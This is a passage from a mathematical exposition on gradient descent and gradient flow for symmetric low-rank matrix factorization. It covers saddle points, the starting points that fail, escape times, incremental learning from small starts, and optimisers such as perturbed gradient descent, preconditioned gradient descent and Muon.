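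The rank-one analysis shows what happens beyond the limit. It studies the loss ½‖BAᵀ − X‖², where the two factors A and B are single columns and X has rank one with singular value σ. Many pairs of factors give the same product, and the pairs in which both columns have the same length have the lowest curvature, 2σ. A step longer than 1/σ therefore makes every minimum unstable. The paper describes three regimes for almost every start in an explicit region around the origin:

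- For η below 1/σ, gradient descent converges to a global minimum.
- For η between 1/σ and 2/σ, it does not converge to any global minimum.
- In the lower part of that range, up to about 1.24/σ, it ends up alternating between two points.

When the two factors are equal, a step of size η on this loss has the same effect as a step of size η/2 on H, so the threshold 1/σ corresponds to 1/(2λ₁). For example, if A = 3 and Y is a single number y, then with η = 0.2, y ends up alternating between about 1.27 and 1.97 instead of settling at √3.

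The starting point can also be too large. For two factors that are single numbers, the paper cites a proof by Liang and Montúfar that almost every start outside the region diverges. The corresponding limit for a single number y in H is y² < λ₁ + 1/η. With λ₁ = 3 and η = 0.05, this means |y| < 4.8. Starting at 5, y moves to −6, then to 13.8, and keeps growing in magnitude. None of these runs contradicts the theorem about saddles, which only rules out stopping at a strict saddle from almost every start.

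### Gradient flow as subspace iteration

For H there is a more direct proof, which also identifies the starts that fail. Gradient flow obeys

dY/dt = 2AY − 2Y(YᵀY)

The matrix A multiplies Y from the left and changes its column space, which is the set of all combinations of its columns. The matrix YᵀY multiplies Y from the right, so it only mixes the existing columns. To separate the two effects, write Y(t) = exp(2At)Y(0)C(t), where exp(2At) has the same eigenvectors as A and the eigenvalues e^(2λᵢt). Substituting this into the equation shows that it holds if the r-by-r matrix C starts as the identity and obeys dC/dt = −2C(YᵀY). The solution of such an equation stays invertible, so C never changes the column space. Therefore

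column space of Y(t) = exp(2At) × column space of Y(0)

Subspace iteration, a classical algorithm for computing eigenvectors, repeatedly multiplies a block of r vectors by A and then makes them perpendicular again so that they do not all align with the leading eigenvector. Gradient flow is a continuous version of this process, with exp(2At) in place of a power of A. The term YYᵀY controls the lengths of the columns and prevents them from all aligning.

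This flow is older than the interest in saddle points. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) traces it to Oja's 1982 model of principal component analysis and gives the full solution, which several earlier papers also contain. On the time scale of H, the solution is

YYᵀ = e^(2At)Y₀ (I + 4Y₀ᵀ [∫₀ᵗ e^(4As) ds] Y₀)⁻¹ Y₀ᵀe^(2At)

where Y₀ is the start.

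### Exactly which starts fail

Suppose that A is positive definite with an eigengap, and let V be the n-by-r matrix of its top r eigenvectors. The r-by-r matrix VᵀY₀ measures the overlap between the start and these eigenvectors. Gradient flow reaches a global minimum if and only if

det(VᵀY₀) ≠ 0

If the determinant is not zero, the columns of Y₀ can be combined to give V plus a remainder in the span of the other eigenvectors. Multiplying by exp(2At) stretches every top eigenvector by at least e^(2λᵣt) and every part of the remainder by at most e^(2λᵣ₊₁t). The column space therefore approaches the span of V with an error that shrinks like e^(−2(λᵣ−λᵣ₊₁)t), which matches the rate given by the lowest curvature at the optimum. By the volume argument in the section on symmetry, the columns remain independent in the limit. The limit is therefore a critical point whose column space is the span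 of V, so it is a global minimum.

If the determinant is zero, some nonzero combination of the columns of Y₀ is perpendicular to all the top r eigenvectors. Multiplying it by exp(2At) keeps it perpendicular to them, so the column space always contains a direction outside the target.

In the running example, VᵀY₀ consists of the first two rows of the start. The same reasoning gives the destination of every start:

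| Starts Y₀ | Dimension of this set | Eigenvectors in the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rows independent | 6 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Rank 2, first two rows dependent, first row not zero | 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Rank 1, first row not zero | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rank 2, first row zero | 4 | 2 and 3 | 4.5 |
| Rank 1, first row zero, second row not zero | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the third row not zero | 2 | 3 | 6.5 |
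| Zero matrix | 0 | none | 7 |

Each dimension is six minus the number of escape directions at the corresponding critical point, as the manifold theorem predicts. Every failing start satisfies the same equation in the six entries of Y₀, so the set of these starts has zero volume.

Tsuzuki and Ohki (2025), in *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices*, study a flow that keeps the columns perpendicular and of length one. For a symmetric positive definite matrix with an eigengap, the flow succeeds under the same determinant condition. With one column, the starting points lie on a sphere, and in three dimensions those that fail form a circle on it. The paper proves convergence from almost every starting point for square matrices that need not be symmetric. For these matrices, the flow finds the directions whose eigenvalues have the largest real parts.

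*Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics for the symmetric low-rank matrix factorization* (Mohammadi, Tinati and colleagues, 2024) covers the case in which Y has r columns and A has r* positive eigenvalues, with r at least r*. The flow then finds the minimum if and only if the r*-by-r overlap matrix has rank r*. Extra columns make this condition easier to satisfy. For example, when r* = 1, a starting point with one column fails if the matrix's single entry is zero, while a starting point with two columns fails only if both entries are zero.

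### Finite steps and rounding error

The identity for the column space is exact for gradient flow but not for gradient descent, because a finite step multiplies Y from the left by I + 2η(A − YYᵀ), which depends on Y. The starting points from which gradient descent fails are therefore a different set than for gradient flow, but by the general theorem this set also has zero volume.

Gradient flow and gradient descent can behave differently even with a single column. For A = diag(3, 2, 1), the start (2, 3, 0) overlaps with e₁, so gradient flow takes it to √3e₁. A step of gradient descent with η = 0.05 multiplies the first entry by 1 + 0.1(3 − 13) = 0 and the second by −0.1. This gives (0, −0.3, 0), from which gradient descent converges to the saddle −√2e₂. Every start of squared length 13 loses its first entry in the same way, so the failing set contains a sphere as well as the plane where the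 first entry is zero. One step maps the sphere into this plane, so the sphere is part of the preimage of a thin set.

With two columns, a finite step can also let gradient descent avoid a saddle that gradient flow reaches from the same start. If the rows of Y₀ are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first two rows are equal and gradient flow ends at the saddle with loss 2. After one step of gradient descent with η = 0.05, the first two rows are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.7), and their determinant has changed from 0 to −0.01. This change is of order η², so it vanishes in the limit of gradient flow.

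With one column, gradient descent started at (0, 1, 1) is exactly perpendicular to the leading eigenvector. In exact arithmetic, each step multiplies the first entry by some number, so that entry stays zero and the run converges to the saddle √2e₂. A computer reproduces this failure when A is diagonal, because zero times any number is also exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic.

If A is the same matrix in a rotated basis, its entries are usually all nonzero, and rounding gives the column a small component along the leading eigenvector, of relative size about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. Near the saddle, each step with η = 0.05 multiplies this component by 1.1, so it reaches order 1 after nearly 400 steps. In single precision, rounding errors are about 500 million times larger, and about 175 steps are enough. The loss hardly changes during most of this time, so a program that stops when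 progress is slow would return the wrong eigenvector.

Rounding errors do not help gradient descent avoid a saddle if all columns of the starting matrix are identical. Tsuzuki and Ohki note that their flow keeps the columns equal, and so does gradient descent on H. A computer that performs the same operations on each column also makes the same rounding errors in each, so the columns remain equal. In the running example, both columns typically converge to √1.5e₁ or both to its negative. Either result is a rotated copy of the saddle with loss 2.5.

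## Starting near a saddle, near zero or near the optimum

Gradient descent almost never stops at a strict saddle, but a run that comes close to one can stay near it for a long time. The delay depends on how far the run is from the starting points that lead to the saddle, and on how steeply the loss curves downwards there. The times below are for gradient flow, and gradient descent with step size η takes roughly t/η steps to cover a time t.

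### The time to leave a saddle

Suppose that Y sits at a saddle except for a small deviation δ along an escape direction with curvature −g. The slope in that direction is about −g times the deviation, so the deviation grows like δ·exp(gt). It reaches order 1, and the run leaves the saddle, after a time of about

t = ln(1/δ)/g

Squaring δ only doubles the time gradient descent takes to leave the saddle. In the running example, where A = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃ has g = 2(2 − 1) = 2 by the swap rule. If the third eigenvalue were 1.99 instead of 1, g would be 2(2 − 1.99) = 0.02.

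| Deviation δ | Time to leave, gap 1 | Steps with η = 0.05, gap 1 | Time to leave, gap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 | 48 | 230 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 97 | 461 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 193 | 921 |

Long delays are also rare. With one column, the starts that fail under gradient flow have no component along v₁. If that component is a standard Gaussian, it lies within δ of zero with probability about 0.8δ. A component within 10⁻⁸ of zero occurs about once in 125 million starts, and with g = 2 it causes a delay of only 9.2. Starts become rarer by a factor of about exp(g) for each further unit of delay.

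Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, study the same question for finite steps and more general losses. They start the run on the surface of a small ball of radius ε around a strict saddle and count the steps until it leaves the ball. *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) continues this work and calls that number the exit time. If the starting point has a large enough component along the escape directions, the exit time is at most of order ln(1/ε), at least for a close approximation of the true path. Dixit and his co-authors call such an exit "linear", meaning that the deviation grows by a constant factor per step, and Li and colleagues use the word in the same way for the saddles of H.

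The theorem assumes a Morse function, one whose matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every critical point. H is Morse when Y has one column and the eigenvalues of A are positive and distinct. With more columns, rotations create directions of zero curvature, so the theorem does not apply directly.

### The same eigengap at the optimum

Near the optimum, the slowest error is the tilt of column r towards vᵣ₊₁, which shrinks like

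exp(−2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)t)

At the last saddle before the optimum, which has vᵣ₊₁ in place of vᵣ, the deviation grows at the same rate, because the escape direction has curvature −2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁). These are the two ends of one motion. In the example, keep the first column at √3e₁ and write the second as (0, u, w). Gradient flow gives

du/dt = 2u(2 − u² − w²)  and  dw/dt = 2w(1 − u² − w²)

The term u² + w² slows both entries equally, so it cancels from the ratio u/w, which grows exactly like exp(2t) along the whole path. If the ratio starts at δ, it passes 1 at time ln(1/δ)/2. After that, w/u is the remaining error and falls like exp(−2t). Going from a deviation δ at the saddle to an error ε at the optimum takes

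(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/ε)) / (2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁))

With δ = ε = 10⁻⁴ and a gap of 1, this time is 9.2, and the run spends half of it leaving the saddle.

When a run starts near the optimum, the gradient norm falls immediately and soon follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with slope −2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁). When it starts near the saddle, the norm rises first. With δ = 10⁻⁴ it begins at 0.0002, peaks at about 1.24 around time 4.7, and is back at 0.0002 around time 9.4. A single small gradient is therefore not enough to tell whether the run is near a saddle or near the optimum. With a gap of 0.01 the peak is only about 0.014, so a program that stops when the gradient norm is below 0.02 would stop near the saddle.

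A random start in a large space is usually far from v₁, but this costs little. For one column with n random entries, the component along v₁ is typically about 1/√n of the total length. Since no other component grows faster than the one along v₂, the column is within 45 degrees of v₁ after a time of at most about

ln(n) / (4(λ₁ − λ₂))

For a million rows, this is 3.5 divided by the gap. *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow* (2022) uses the same comparison of growth rates to prove exponential convergence for a related flow.

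The number of steps depends on the relative gap and scales with λ₁/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁). Multiplying A by 10 divides every gradient-flow time by 10, but it also divides the largest usable step size by 10, because that step size is proportional to 1/λ₁. The one-column theorem of Chi and colleagues has the same dependence, but it covers only starts within (λ₁ − λ₂)/(15√λ₁) of the optimum. For A = diag(3, 2, 1) that distance is 0.04, while the optimum has length 1.73. The formula for gradient flow is not restricted to starts near the optimum.

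A small gap delays only the separation of the eigenvectors on either side of it. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, 2, 1.99 and 1, and r = 2. The unwanted part along e₄ shrinks like exp(−2t) and the part along e₃ like exp(−0.02t), both relative to the part along e₂. The columns soon lie in the span of the top three eigenvectors, and the loss is then close to its minimum. Tsuzuki and Ohki analyse their flow under the weaker assumption that the gap comes after some λₘ with m ≥ r.

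If Y has at least as many columns as A has positive eigenvalues, it can fit all the corresponding eigenvectors, so the eigengap no longer matters. The slowest rate then depends on the eigenvalue of A closest to zero. If that eigenvalue is zero, convergence is no longer exponential, as in the earlier example of a spare column. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* also notes this.

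### One eigenvector at a time from a small start

Practitioners often start training from very small random numbers, which puts Y close to the zero matrix. The simplest case is a start whose columns are tiny multiples of different eigenvectors. Each column then keeps its direction. If a column has length y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, gradient flow gives dy/dt = 2(a − y²)y. The squared length x = y² is an eigenvalue of YYᵀ and obeys

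dx/dt = 4ax − 4x²

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. From a starting value x₀ the solution is

x(t) = a / (1 + (a/x₀ − 1)exp(−4at))

and x reaches half its final value at

t = ln(a/x₀ − 1) / (4a)

With x₀ = 10⁻⁶, the eigenvalue 3 arrives at time 1.24 and the eigenvalue 2 at time 1.81. The loss starts at 7, drops towards 2.5 when the first eigenvector appears and falls to 0.5 when the second does. The loss is 2.5 at the saddle whose only nonzero column is √3e₁, so the run passes from the zero matrix to this saddle and then to the optimum. It bypasses the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃ because the component along e₂ outgrows the one along e₃. This is saddle-to-saddle learning, in which training pauses near one saddle after another and gains an eigenvector each time.

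The plateaus are clear only when x₀ is very small. For an eigenvalue a, the rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes ln(81)/(4a) regardless of x₀, or 0.37 for a = 3 and 0.55 for a = 2. At x₀ = 10⁻⁶ there is hardly any plateau, because the second rise begins just after the first ends. At x₀ = 10⁻¹² the arrival times are 2.39 and 3.54, and the plateau lasts about 0.7.

### From three phases to a closed formula

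A general small start mixes all the eigenvectors in every column. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, gave an influential account of what happens then. They studied the recovery of a matrix of rank r* from measurements, using a Y with at least 2r* columns and finite steps of size μ. They divided the run into three phases:

- **Alignment.** While Y is tiny, gradient descent acts almost like subspace iteration and turns the columns towards the leading eigenvectors.
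- **Saddle avoidance.** The r*-th singular value of Y grows by a constant factor per step until it is about as large as the target requires.
- **Local refinement.** YYᵀ converges quickly to the target, up to an error that depends on the size of the start.

Their bound on the length of each phase is a logarithm divided by μλ, where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the target and also its eigengap. For the alignment phase, the logarithm is ln(2κ²√(n/r)) when r ≤ n, where κ is the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues, so extra columns shorten this phase. For saddle avoidance, it is ln(√λ/α), where α is the scale of the start. With n = 1,000, r = 10, κ = 2 and α = 10⁻⁶√λ, the two logarithms are 4.4 and 13.8, so the small start accounts for most of the wait. The final error is of order α^(21/16), so a smaller start takes slightly longer but gives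 a much more accurate result.

*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2021) proves the polynomial-time result for two separate factors mentioned at the start. Its bound also has two logarithms, one for a warm-up and one for local convergence.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, replace the phases with an exact formula, the solution of the matrix equation for YYᵀ. They use it to calculate time windows in which YYᵀ is within a chosen error of A's best approximation of rank one, then rank two, and so on. Their loss has the factor ¼, so its flow runs at half the speed of the flow on H.

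For the running example with three columns, each starting along its own eigenvector with x₀ = 10⁻¹², an error of 0.1 gives these windows on the clock of H:

| Best approximation of A | Window |
|---|---|
| Rank one | 2.68 to 3.17 |
| Rank two | 4.02 to 6.33 |
| Rank three | from 8.03 |

Stopping inside a window gives a low-rank approximation without fixing the rank in advance. The windows are all non-empty only if x₀ is below about 10⁻⁷, so the earlier start of 10⁻⁶ is too large for this accuracy. Min and Vidal also prove a version for general starts if Y₀Y₀ᵀ is invertible, which requires Y₀ to have at least as many columns as rows. They leave r < n, the usual case for spectral losses, to future work.

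### Alignment before the loss falls

The formula for the column space in the previous section shows why a general small start behaves like the simple one. The ratio between the components along e₂ and e₃ grows like exp(2t) however small Y is. By the time the eigenvalue 2 arrives, at t = 1.81, this ratio has grown by a factor of about 38. With x₀ = 10⁻¹² the factor is about 1,200. The directions improve during this time, while the loss hardly changes.

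Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, work this out for a network that multiplies its input by two matrices Vᵀ and U in turn. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, training it amounts to minimising ½‖UVᵀ − C‖² for a fixed matrix C. They start U at zero and V at a random matrix with perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ, and they let ρ shrink towards zero. At any fixed time the loss is still at its initial value in this limit, but the singular vectors of UVᵀ are already turning towards those of C. For the top k singular vectors, the distance from the right subspace falls at least as fast as

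exp(−(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t)

where the σ's are the singular values of C. Their flow also runs at half the speed of the flow on H, so this is the same rate as at the optimum, 2(λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The loss starts to fall only at times proportional to ln(1/ρ). At time s·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned the singular values above 1/(2s) and none of those below, as long as U and V have enough columns. For H the threshold is 1/(4s). With x₀ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold at time 1.5 is 2.3, so the eigenvalue 3 has been learned but the eigenvalue 2 has not. Martin and his co-authors prove that the intermediate limits are strict saddles. They credit the saddle-to-saddle mechanism to a 2021 paper by Jacot and colleagues, and earlier researchers had already described the sequential learning in linear networks. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) treats learning in steps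 from a small start as established and extends it to tensors (arrays with more than two indices).

The loss falls in distinct steps only when the eigenvalues are well separated. Martin and his co-authors also study growing matrices in which the number of singular values to be learned increases in proportion to the matrix size. Neighbouring singular values then crowd together, and the steps merge into a smooth decline. Without a gap, their bound on the average squared distance between subspaces falls only like 1/t instead of exponentially. Their simulations of the smooth decline, with 500 dimensions, start at ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far below practical values.

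*Direction-Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2026) studies a variant that stores the directions and lengths of the columns separately. It reports that the gradient norm drops by orders of magnitude at each plateau, but its theorem assumes that each eigenvalue is at least ten times the next. In the graph application the leading eigenvalues are nearly equal, so the loss curve would probably show a few broad declines rather than one step per eigenvector.

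The pauses also depend on the algorithm. In numerical comparisons, *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) finds that gradient flow on YYᵀ stays longer at each saddle and leaves more abruptly than a flow that works with the logarithm of the matrix. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026) reports that Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions of a matrix update a similar size, avoids the long sequence of pauses. But in a one-column problem with eigenvalues s and 1, Muon's alignment stalls as s approaches 1.

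### A loss on which gradient descent takes exponential time

These waiting times are logarithmic in the size of the start or the deviation, but a loss with only strict saddles does not guarantee this. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent needs exponentially many steps in d when it starts from a uniformly random point in a cube. A similar result holds for Gaussian starts. The function and its derivatives are bounded by polynomials in d, so the delay does not come from extreme steepness.

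The run has to pass d strict saddles in a fixed order. Near the first saddle the function is

−γx₁² + Lx₂²

with L > γ > 0, and near the second it is, up to a constant, L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂². To leave the first saddle, x₁ has to grow, which it does at the rate 2γ. Meanwhile x₂ shrinks at the rate 2L. But x₂ is the variable that has to grow at the second saddle, so the run arrives there with a much smaller deviation than it started with. Every later variable shrinks during all the earlier escapes.

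Suppose L = γ = 1, every variable starts at 10⁻², and moving between saddles takes no time. The first escape takes 2.3 units of time. By then x₂ has shrunk to 10⁻⁴, so the second escape takes 4.6. By the end of the second, x₃ has shrunk to 10⁻⁸, so the third takes 9.2. Each later escape also takes twice as long as the one before, and for general L and γ the factor is (L + γ)/γ. Du and his co-authors use γ = 1 and L ≈ 2.72, and prove that gradient descent needs more than 3.72^(d−1) steps. This is about 136,000 steps for ten saddles and 69 billion for twenty. In their simulations with five and ten variables, the flat stretches of the loss curve lengthened by a constant factor from one saddle to the next.

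On H, the component along the escape direction needed later does not shrink in this way, because the eigenvector components rank in the same order by growth rate at every saddle. For example, consider a run with a single column and A = diag(3, 2, 1) that starts close to the saddle e₃, in the direction (10⁻⁸, 10⁻², 1). The component along e₂ overtakes the one along e₃ at time 2.3, and the run approaches the saddle √2e₂, which it can leave only along e₁. During the first escape, the component along e₁ grew faster than the one along e₂, and their ratio rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The second escape therefore takes another 4.6, rather than the 6.9 it would have taken if the ratio had stayed at 10⁻⁶.

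The same holds for any number of columns, because under gradient flow the error in the column space shrinks at the rate 2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) or faster wherever the run is. Let T be that error at the start, measured as the largest ratio between the part outside the span of the top r eigenvectors and the part inside. The columns then span the right subspace to within an error ε after a time of at most

ln(T/ε) / (2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁))

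The column lengths may need a further time of about ln(1/s)/(2λᵣ), where s is the smallest singular value of the overlap matrix VᵀY₀. The number of saddles does not appear in either expression. A small gap slows the run in proportion to 1/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁), but not exponentially in the size of the matrix.

Du and his co-authors do not rule out fast convergence for functions with special structure, and the example they give is close to H. *Global Convergence of Non-Convex Gradient Descent for Computing Matrix Squareroot* (2015), by Jain and colleagues, minimises the squared error between a positive definite matrix M and U², where U is square. Every saddle of that loss is a matrix of less than full rank. Gradient descent from a suitable multiple of the identity stays away from all of them, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The guarantee weakens in proportion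 to the cube of the start's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value), which grows as the start approaches a matrix of less than full rank.

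## First-order methods that leave saddles faster

First-order methods use gradients but no second derivatives. Near a saddle, plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to its deviation from the saddle, so it moves slowly when the deviation is small. Random noise increases the deviation, while preconditioning and orthogonalisation make the steps larger.

### Random kicks

Chi Jin and his co-authors introduced perturbed gradient descent in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017). The method works as follows:

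1. Take ordinary gradient steps while the gradient norm is above a small threshold.
2. When the norm falls below the threshold, add a random vector drawn uniformly from a small ball, then take a fixed number of ordinary steps.
3. If the loss has fallen by a set amount, carry on. If not, stop and return the point from before the kick.

The last step matters because a small gradient alone does not distinguish a saddle from the optimum.

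The guarantee applies to a loss f of d variables whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L and whose second derivatives have Lipschitz constant K. With high probability, the method returns a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√(Kε). The number of steps is at most of order

L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

times the fourth power of a logarithm that contains d. Without the logarithm, this is the classical bound for gradient descent to reach any point with a small gradient, saddles included.

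A small kick is enough because the kicks that leave gradient descent stuck near the saddle form a very thin set. Suppose two starting points differ by a distance w along an escape direction with curvature −g. Under gradient descent their separation grows roughly like w·exp(gt), so they cannot both stay near the saddle for long. The stuck points on any line parallel to the escape direction must therefore lie in a short interval. In the proof, this interval has length at most p·s/√d, where p is a small number, s is the radius of the ball and d is the dimension. A random point in the ball has a component of about s/√d along any given direction, so it lands in the interval with probability less than p.

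The escape time grows only logarithmically with the dimension d because the deviation from the saddle grows exponentially. By the escape-time formula, escaping after a kick of radius s takes a time of about ln(√d/s)/g. At the saddle of the running example with columns √3e₁ and e₃, g = 2 and Y has d = 6 entries. If Y had a million entries and g and s stayed the same, the escape would take only 3.0 units of time longer.

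Perturbations help most when a run has to pass many saddles. Du and colleagues prove that perturbed gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps on the loss where plain gradient descent needs exponentially many. In the simplified version of that loss described earlier, each escape without perturbations takes twice as long as the one before, so passing ten saddles takes about 2,360 units of time, compared with 23 if a perturbation restores the deviation to 10⁻² at every saddle.

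On H, the escape times do not compound in this way, and a random start already does the work of a kick. A kick is still useful for the starts that fail exactly, such as the zero matrix or a Y with identical columns. When A has rank exactly r, *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* proves convergence to a global minimum from any start, including the zero matrix. From there, the number of steps is at most of order

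r(λ₁/λᵣ)⁴ + (λ₁/λᵣ)·ln(λᵣ/ε)

where ε is now the distance to the minimum and the first term also carries a fourth power of a logarithm. H has no global Lipschitz constant, but the proof shows that the kicks do not drive Y far beyond its initial size or √λ₁, whichever is larger. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) treats other losses without such a constant by choosing the step size and the kick from the loss at the start.

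When A has a higher rank, the general theorem gives a bound that grows like one over the fourth power of the eigengap, although the escape time grows only like one over the gap. Jin and his co-authors suspect that the fourth power is an artefact of the theorem, and they are probably right. The method's practical drawback is its extra parameters: the threshold, the radius, the waiting time and the required fall in the loss.

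### Why minibatch noise is different

Training on minibatches also adds noise to the gradient, but this noise may not bring the same benefit. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, add Gaussian noise at every step. They require the noise to have light tails and a variance that stays above some positive number in every direction. Minibatch noise need not satisfy the second condition.

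For H, it is easy to see where the condition fails. A minibatch step has the form

Y ← Y + 2ηRY

where R is a noisy estimate of A − YYᵀ. If Y is zero, the step is zero for every minibatch, so training never leaves the zero matrix. Similarly, an empty column stays empty and two identical columns stay identical. Minibatch noise can therefore never fill an empty column, whereas a random kick does so immediately. At the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃, every sampled pair of data points also gives a zero gradient, because A is diagonal. In a rotated basis, the sampled gradients at that saddle are generally not zero, and the noise can push Y away.

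*Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (2018) shows that a minibatch step can replace the artificial perturbation if the average squared component of the sampled gradient along the escape direction stays above some positive number. Jin and colleagues point out that this number generally shrinks like 1/d, which makes the bound grow like d⁴. *Escaping Saddle Points with Stochastically Controlled Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2021) cites an observation that in neural networks this number does not shrink as the network grows. For minibatches combined with added noise, Jin and colleagues' bound is of order ε⁻⁴ when each sampled gradient is Lipschitz and d·ε⁻⁴ otherwise.

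With large steps, minibatch noise can even pull a run towards a local maximum, as *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows. Suppose that Y is a single number y near zero, that the true eigenvalue is 3, and that minibatches estimate it as 10 or −4 with equal probability. With η = 0.1, a step multiplies y by 3 or by 0.2. The average factor is 1.6, the same as with exact gradients, but two steps, one of each kind, multiply y by 0.6. In a typical run, y therefore shrinks towards zero, a local maximum of the loss.

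### Spare columns and preconditioning

A common reason for giving Y more columns than the target's rank is to certify the result. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization with Global Optimality Certification* (Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang, 2023) shows that a point's loss is close to the global minimum if its gradient is small, it has almost no negative curvature, and its columns are nearly dependent. A spare column close to zero makes the columns nearly dependent, so a run that ends with one can be certified as near-optimal if it also meets the gradient and curvature conditions.

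The price is slow convergence. Near the solution, a gradient step multiplies the excess loss by about

1 − cη·λmin(YᵀY)

where c is a positive constant and λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. If every column is needed, λmin stays positive and the loss falls exponentially. With a spare column, λmin tends to zero as Y approaches the solution, and progress fades. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes excess rank as an extreme case of ill-conditioning, in which λ₁/λᵣ is infinite. For the spare column ye₂ with loss ½y⁴ and y starting at 1, plain gradient descent with η = 0.05 needs about 3.5 million steps to bring the loss down to 10⁻¹².

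Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by an r-by-r matrix:

Y ← Y − η∇H(Y)(YᵀY + νI)⁻¹

The inverse enlarges the step for short columns and shrinks it for long ones. The small number ν > 0 limits the enlargement. The best value of ν depends on the distance to the solution, so Zhang and his co-authors recompute it at every step as

ν = ‖∇H(Y)(YᵀY)^(−½)‖

which is of the same order as the remaining error. For the spare column this gives ν = 2y². A step then multiplies y by 1 − 2η/3, and the loss reaches 10⁻¹² after about 200 steps instead of 3.5 million.

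If ν stays fixed, the slow-down returns once y² is much smaller than ν, but if ν is zero, steps can become far too long. For example, suppose the target has a small eigenvalue 0.01 along e₂ and the column is 0.001e₂. With ν = 0 and η = 0.05, one step lengthens the column to about 1, ten times what the target requires. Zhang and his co-authors observed such erratic behaviour in an earlier method that uses ν = 0.

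Near the solution, the method provably needs a number of steps that grows only like ln(1/ε), whatever the number of spare columns or the ratio λ₁/λᵣ. On a benign landscape, a version with random perturbations achieves this from any start. Inverting the matrix adds work of order r³ per step, which is small when r is much smaller than n.

The theorem does not cover a spectral loss in which A has rank above r, and preconditioning helps less there. Near the optimum, the error that tilts column r towards vᵣ₊₁ shrinks at the rate

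2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/λᵣ

so it still depends on the gap. If the third eigenvalue in the running example is 1.99, then even with η = 0.25 each decimal digit takes about 900 steps.

### Orthogonalised updates

The Muon optimiser changes the gradient more drastically. Any matrix G has a singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values. Muon takes a step in the direction UVᵀ, which has the same singular vectors but all singular values equal to one:

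Y ← Y − ηUVᵀ

In practice, it orthogonalises a running average of gradients and approximates UVᵀ to avoid the cost of a full decomposition.

In February 2026, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, proved that the singular values then grow at a uniform rate. They study the loss ½‖PQ − M‖², a simple model of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large network by training a low-rank correction PQ to its weights. The theorem makes these assumptions:

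- M has rank r and distinct singular values. An appendix treats the case in which r is smaller than the rank.
- P starts at zero and Q starts with small independent Gaussian entries.
- Time is continuous, without momentum.
- The orthogonalisation is slightly smoothed: it replaces a singular value s with s/√(s² + β) for a very small β.

After a short initial period, the square roots of all the singular values of PQ grow together at a speed close to 1, each until its singular value is close to its target. The one with the smallest target therefore gets there first. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−cr) for an unspecified constant c, so it may be weak when r is 2.

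For a single pair of aligned numbers p and q, gradient flow gives dp/dt = (σ − pq)q, which is almost zero when q is small. Orthogonalisation keeps only the sign of this derivative, so p, q and √(pq) all grow at speed 1. The time needed to leave the saddle at zero therefore hardly depends on the size of the initial values, and the pauses of saddle-to-saddle learning disappear.

Kang and colleagues also prove that from almost every starting point, their flow either reaches a global minimum or grows without limit. A penalty on the squared size of P and Q rules out unlimited growth. The result does not cover finite step sizes.

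With finite steps of constant length, Muon does not converge. If Y is a single number and η = 0.05, y ends up oscillating around √3. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* shows that halving the step at every iteration near the solution gives exponential convergence. It also describes a trap near zero, where a run with too long a step bounces between opposite sides of the origin. In the two-number problem, a run started at (−η/2, η/2) does this forever. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that with geometrically shrinking steps, the number of iterations does not depend on λ₁/λᵣ, even with spare columns.

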